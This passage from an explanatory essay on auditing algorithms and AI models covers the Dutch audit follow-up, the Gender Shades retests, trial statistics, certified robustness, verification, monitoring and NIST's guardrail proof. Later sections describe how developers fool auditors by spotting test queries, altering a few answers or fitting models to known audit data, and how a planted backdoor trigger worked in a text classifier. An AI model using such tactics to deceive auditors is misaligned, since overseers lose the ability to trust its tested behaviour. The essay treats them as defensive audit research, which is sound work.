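The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) gives an unusually full record of what happened after an audit. The Court chose algorithms that affected many people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems. Some applied fixed rules, for example to calculate state pensions, but the police's Crime Anticipation System was a predictive model. According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the government's online Algorithm Register, it used logistic regression to forecast crime in squares of 125 by 125 metres.

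Three algorithms met all the basic requirements. Six did not, and the six organisations responsible for them did not know whether only the necessary staff could access or change the algorithm and its data. The Court relied on documents, interviews and observation, so it assessed the safeguards but did not measure how well the algorithms resisted attack.

The responsible state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, promised to address the shortcomings and asked each ministry's information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use in the meantime. The interior ministry's letter *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022) contains their replies.

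| Organisation and algorithm | Reply |
|---|---|
| Identity data office, passport photos | Accepted the findings on its safeguards, and immediately assessed privacy risks and set requirements for its supplier |
| Enterprise agency, pandemic support | Had repaired one fault and taken measures on three others; stopping would harm businesses |
| Benefits office, housing benefit | Said general IT safeguards covered the algorithm, and drew up a risk acceptance agreement |
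| Police, crime forecasts | Disputed the criteria and the impression of high risk |
| Migration department, record search | Called the risks acceptable; a project to meet government security rules was due to finish in 2022 |
| Social Insurance Bank, state pensions | Said other controls covered the risk of unauthorised access |

All six algorithms stayed in use. This isn't necessarily a failure, because switching an algorithm off can also do harm. *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), a set of answers to parliament, estimates the extra work without the pandemic support model at about 252,000 hours. But the officers who approved continued use worked for the organisations and ministries concerned, so their approval was not independent.

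The police argued that the Court had applied the general privacy law instead of the one for police data. If they were right, some of the privacy findings may have needed revision. The argument doesn't apply to the finding on access, because the Court had based its IT criteria on an international security standard and the government's own rules. The Court called the replies from the police and the migration organisation worrying and asked the responsible minister to have both organisations address the risks.

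The government later told parliament that the Court had judged 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective, and that most of the others existed but were poorly documented. A single pass-or-fail verdict had not shown these differences. The police also said that, after talking to the auditors, they had started blocking certain data on arrival instead of removing it later. So at least one change came before the report was published.

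It is harder to credit the audit with the later decision to drop the Crime Anticipation System. The police phased the system out from 1 December 2025, after their own evaluation. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, the justice minister, van Weel (2026), explained that its practical value was unclear, that its criteria no longer met current standards, and that repairs would not be worth the effort. His letter does not mention the 2022 audit.

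Problems with the government's other algorithms also persisted after the audit. In October 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half lacked a proper risk assessment, and only 5 per cent were in the public register, as DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports. Readers cannot use the earlier audit to estimate how common security weaknesses were among these systems, because the Court had chosen its nine algorithms for their risk, as it told parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2023).

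### Companies named in a face-analysis audit

Gender Shades provides clearer evidence of change. It audited commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017, without company names in the text, and published the names in February 2018.

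All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 points. The repeat test also included Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4 and 22.5 per cent.

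This suggests that publicly naming several competitors in the same report can get companies to act quickly, though it doesn't prove that naming caused all of the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well, and the three named companies might have released better versions anyway.

IBM's figures also show why an auditor should do the retest. The company reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs, while the independent test found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. A developer of the fraud score could produce a similarly flattering result by leaving out claims close to the threshold, which are the ones a fraudster would file.

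Gender Shades was a fairness audit, so it is better evidence of companies' willingness to make repairs than of how long a security repair lasts. The people in the photographs were not trying to fool the models, and publishing the error rates gave nobody a new way to attack the models. An insurer that blocks one published attack may face a different one the next month. For a security finding, the auditor would have to publish enough to pressure the developer while withholding the attack instructions, and the retest would have to include new attacks as well as the old one.

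## What a clean audit does and does not prove

Suppose the insurer repairs the leaking preview page and the next auditors find nothing serious. Their report might read: "From 1 to 19 March, two testers with white-box access ran the tests listed below on version 3.2 of the fraud score, at a threshold of 0.5, and found no weakness above low severity." To conclude from this that the fraud score is secure, a reader must also assume that the search was strong enough to find any serious weakness, that the testers examined the same model that scores customers' claims, and that nothing relevant has changed since 19 March. A busy director may overlook these assumptions.

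### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the testers draw 300 false claims at random from a defined population, and the model catches them all. If it really missed 1 per cent of such claims, the chance of catching 300 in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If a model completes 300 trials without a miss, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below about 1 per cent. For n trials without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The calculation does not require knowledge of how the model works, so a black-box auditor can use it.

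The limit applies only to claims drawn in the same way, but an attacker chooses which claims to file. The dishonest programmer whose software passes any claim for exactly 7,312.48 would file that amount every time.

Auditors can simulate the real threat more closely by making each trial an attack. For example, they can draw 300 confirmed frauds at random and let an attack program try to get each one past the model. If it fails on all of them, that program, with the same budget, would probably succeed on fewer than 1 per cent of similar frauds. A better program might succeed on many more, which is why auditors use adaptive tests. No practical search would expose a provably undetectable backdoor.

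### Certificates instead of searches

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. This proof, called a certificate, guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the decision in a given case. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that linear classifiers already have a certificate, because the distance to the decision boundary is easy to calculate. For the claim of 6,000 in the running example, that distance is the 0.45 from the evasion test.

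Neural networks have no such simple formula, but randomized smoothing can provide a certificate for them. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. With two classes, if the model gives that answer with probability p, the certified distance is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't turn a large majority into a minority. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is 0.64. For the fraud score with the same noise, p is about 0.82 and R is 0.45, which matches the exact distance.

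The method reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested it on photographs from 1,000 categories and could certify correct answers for 49 per cent of the photographs against changes of length 0.5, but for only 12 per cent against changes of length 3. A change of length 1 can turn one of a pixel's colour values from its minimum to its maximum, or shift 1,000 values by about 3 per cent of the range. The stronger noise they used for the longer distance also reduced ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 per cent.

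It also takes a lot of computation. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that certifying 50,000 photographs with up to 100,000 runs each took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. They train a second model to predict the result of the noisy runs, so that each new input needs only one run. This came within 0.84 percentage points of the original method's certified accuracy. However, the guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. An auditor who certifies a sample of ordinary X-rays can meet that condition, but a hospital can't rely on the guarantee to check an X-ray that somebody may already have altered.

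A hospital also can't just add a certificate to a classifier it has bought. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers the smoothed model. The hospital would therefore have to use that version every day. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), the original model typically needs training with noise before the certificates become useful. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticises smoothing because it relies on a sample of noisy runs and so can certify an input wrongly, usually less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The paper instead builds networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, which gives guarantees that hold with certainty, and extends the approach to models with billions of parameters.

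Formal verification can prove other properties too. A program takes a network and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on this year's contest between such programs. One set of problems came from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. The programs had to prove, for example, that the estimate stays within an expected range for given readings. A similar property for the fraud score is that a larger claim never gets a lower score, which is clear from the positive weight on the amount.

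The contest's networks ranged from collision-avoidance models with 300 neurons to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some problems for the classifier allowed changes to only one pixel. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. A program may run out of time and prove nothing, or it may contain a mistake. The organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, and one set of problems contained hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, which may change the result in a very close case.

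Certificates are most useful when the attacker's options resemble the changes the certificates cover, such as small alterations to an image. They help the insurer much less, because a certified distance of 0.45 offers no protection against a fraudster who splits a claim in two or files it through a partner.

### Whether the auditor saw the real model

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) analyses the possibility that a developer could answer the auditor with a well-behaved model and then switch to another. A developer who recognises the test queries doesn't need a second model, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a developer may need to change very few answers. In a fairness test with 400 queries, split equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide a gap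 of one percentage point. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

In the insurer's trimming test, 46 of 200 frauds passed and the limit was 20, so a cheating developer would have to change 26 answers. The auditor can probably detect this if it has already learned, through ordinary customer accounts, that five of those 46 claims pass. A developer who picks 26 of the 46 at random has only about a 1 per cent chance of leaving all five unchanged. The check fails if the developer finds the five claims in its logs. Control queries also work badly when the developer needs to change few answers. If it alters two answers among 400, even 50 randomly placed control queries would catch the cheating only about 22 per cent of the time.

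Godinot and colleagues propose a cryptographic method that lets an auditor check a developer's answers without revealing which ones. The developer first scores many more cases than the auditor will check and commits to the answers, and the auditor then retrieves some of them. A developer who can't tell which 200 answers will be checked has to leave a safety margin, so in the trimming test it would need to bring the pass rate down to about 7 per cent instead of 10. In their experiments, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation. Retrieving one answer took about a tenth of a second from a database large enough for billions of yes-or-no answers. In one dataset, though, where the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 control queries.

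If the insurer runs the model on its own computers, regularly comparing file fingerprints is simpler. The insurer should also fingerprint the settings and the code that prepares the data, because someone could change the threshold without touching the model file. If the developer hosts the model, the insurer can't calculate the fingerprint and has to trust the one the developer reports.

Cryptography can fill that gap. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual method. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that ties the developer to one model without revealing its parameters. The developer then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which shows that the answer came from the committed model and reveals nothing else about the model.

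Luck and colleagues examined nine published cryptographic schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. The main problem is that a developer who knows the audit data beforehand can build a model that behaves well on those cases and badly on others. In one experiment, such a model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on new data of the same kind. The cryptography had not failed, since the developer used the same model throughout. The remedy is for the developer to commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh test cases. An auditor without cryptography can follow the same order by recording the model file's fingerprint before choosing the test cases.

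That order also helps stop a developer from training 50 versions of a model and submitting the one that does best on an announced test. If each version had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 92 per cent of the time. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) notes that even retraining the model from the same code and data would not expose this selection. It suggests that developers register in advance how they will choose a model, and that auditors check the code and data against that plan.

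Proofs for every answer are harder to put into practice than fingerprints. Godinot and colleagues say that such proofs usually need the developer's active cooperation and may take a lot of computing, while secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes a framework for extending such proofs to live measurements, including changes in the model's behaviour over time.

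For the fraud score, unannounced queries would take much less work. A few weeks after the audit, the auditor could invent a customer with the same history as the one in the running example and submit claims of 4,790 and 4,810. Only the first should pass. If somebody had changed the constant by as little as 0.1, the limit would have moved by 200 and one of the answers would be different. A few such pairs for customers with different histories would reveal most changes to the parameters or the threshold, but not a hidden exception for one amount.

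### When the result expires

Even an honest developer will change the model. When the insurer retrains its fraud-scoring model on this year's claims, the model gets new parameters that nobody has attacked yet.

The audit's trimming result can stop holding when the world changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose repair prices rise by 20 per cent. An honest claim that used to be 4,200 is now 5,040, and the insurer investigates it. After enough complaints, a manager reasonably raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, which moves the limit for the customer in the running example from 4,800 to about 5,600. A fraudster with a false claim of 6,000 now has to trim only about 400 from it, instead of 1,200, to avoid investigation.

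New attacks can also invalidate a clean result even when the model and its surroundings have not changed. The credit model, for example, withstood an older attack but not the one by Simonetto and colleagues.

A full audit after every small change would be too expensive, so the insurer could match the work to the event.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Routine retraining | The saved attack programs, and checks on the new training records |
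| New threshold | The trimming test, and the share of honest claims flagged |
| New feature, type of model or supplier | The full audit |
| Shift in claims or customers | The attack tests, on recent claims |
| New published attack on similar models | That attack, adapted to the fraud score |
| No known change | The full audit, at an interval set by the possible harm |

The last row is a safeguard against changes that nobody noticed. A one-year interval might suit the fraud score, but a model that refuses claims automatically probably needs a shorter one.

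### Repairs that affect other risks

Repairing a model also changes it, and can affect risks the repair was not meant to address. Waheed and colleagues used AMULET, their collection of attacks and defences, to test whether adversarial training against evasion makes a model easier to copy. On photographs of faces, the copy's agreement with the original rose from 88 to nearly 100 per cent as they strengthened the training. The original's accuracy fell from 81 to 66 per cent at the same time, so an attacker would get a closer copy of a less accurate model. On census records, agreement rose from 95 to 98 per cent.

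Waheed and colleagues conclude only that adversarial training may make copying easier, and their evidence is mixed. Their comparison did not include a model without adversarial training. In another experiment in the paper, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals 95 per cent of the time on faces and 99 per cent on census records. Light adversarial training may therefore have made copying harder, although the models in the two experiments were not identical.

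Some tools identify a stolen model by comparing its decision boundary with the original's. Earlier research found that adversarial training can make these tools fail, so a developer who fixes an evasion weakness this way could lose the ability to prove a theft.

A repair for one risk sometimes reduces another, but only up to a point. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model adapted to classify short texts as positive or negative. With 67 poisoned records out of 67,349, the trigger worked 99 per cent of the time. Training with differential privacy at an ε of 1 reduced this to 2 per cent, because the method limits the influence of each record. With 3,367 poisoned records, the trigger still worked 99 per cent of the time even with this training. The privacy protection also lowered accuracy by between five and eight percentage points.

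An auditor can't reliably predict such effects from the type of repair. After a substantial repair, the retest should cover the other attacks in the audit plan as well as the attack that prompted the repair.

### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it believes supports replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, set out the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which a journal published in May 2026.

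The paper considers a chatbot with a finite set of rules, or guardrails, for blocking forbidden prompts. Its main theorem, adapted from a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, shows that any program that checks proofs will fail to verify some true statement of the form "every program that outputs this forbidden prompt is longer than n".

The proof first shows that some forbidden prompts need a program longer than n. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts because anyone can lengthen one with harmless text. Now suppose the checker could verify that a particular prompt needs a program longer than n. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a prompt for which this was verified, and output it. For large n, this search program is shorter than n, which contradicts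 the verified claim that the prompt needs a longer program.

The theorem alone does not prove Vassilev's conclusion, repeated in NIST's announcement, that some prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how short a program can produce a prompt, not about whether a filter blocks that prompt. A filter that rejects everything, for example, is useless but lets no forbidden prompt through. Proving the broader conclusion would require assuming that the filter lets useful prompts through, and then showing that some harmful prompt can always pass as useful. That may well be true of chatbots, but the many successful attacks Vassilev cites are empirical evidence rather than proof.

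Vassilev also states that the results apply to every type of AI system, because all of them rely on computation. This argument is weak for small predictive models. The fraud score has no prompts or guardrails, and it has only about 561 million possible inputs, given a million possible amounts below 10,000, up to ten past claims and up to 50 years as a customer. A computer could run a copy of the software on all of them and would find the exception for 7,312.48. The paper also makes an argument for prompts of limited length, but it requires inputs too complex for a short program to produce, and an insurance claim with three numbers is too simple. Testing an X-ray classifier on every possible input is impractical because it would take too much computing, not because of Gödel's theorem.

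NIST recommends red teams that keep looking for new attacks, regular updates in response, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice does not depend on the proof, because retraining, changing data and new attacks are sufficient reasons for an insurer or a hospital to follow it.

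### False comfort and useful evidence

Critics can argue that a clean audit does harm when people rely on it too much. Luck and colleagues warn that certificates tied to one set of audit data "risk creating a false sense of security". A supplier can print "independently audited" in a brochure long after replacing the version that was tested. Managers who see a pass may stop asking questions even though attacks continue.

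Against this, a commissioner has to decide whether to use the model with or without an audit, and limited evidence is better than none. Suppose the insurer believes there is a 40 per cent chance that its model has a serious weakness, and that the audit would find such a weakness 70 per cent of the time. After a clean result, the chance is

0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 0.17

If the weakness would cost 500,000, a clean audit lowers the expected loss from 200,000 to about 83,000. If the audit found such weaknesses only 20 per cent of the time, a clean result would still leave a 35 per cent chance that the model has one. The insurer could roughly estimate an auditor's detection rate by planting a few known weaknesses in a test copy, though real ones may be harder to find.

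In the same example, the critics would be right if the insurer responded to the clean result by cancelling its monthly checks on payouts. An attack would then go unnoticed for longer and cost 1.5 million, and the expected loss would be about 250,000, more than before the audit. The insurer would have made a bad decision based on accurate information from the audit.

The case for auditing therefore depends partly on what the commissioner does with a clean result. Auditors can make misuse harder by refusing to summarise their work as a pass, and by stating the version, the date, the attacks tried and the events that would invalidate the result. The commissioner can use the contract to require any advertisement mentioning the audit to include the same details, and can continue the monthly checks.
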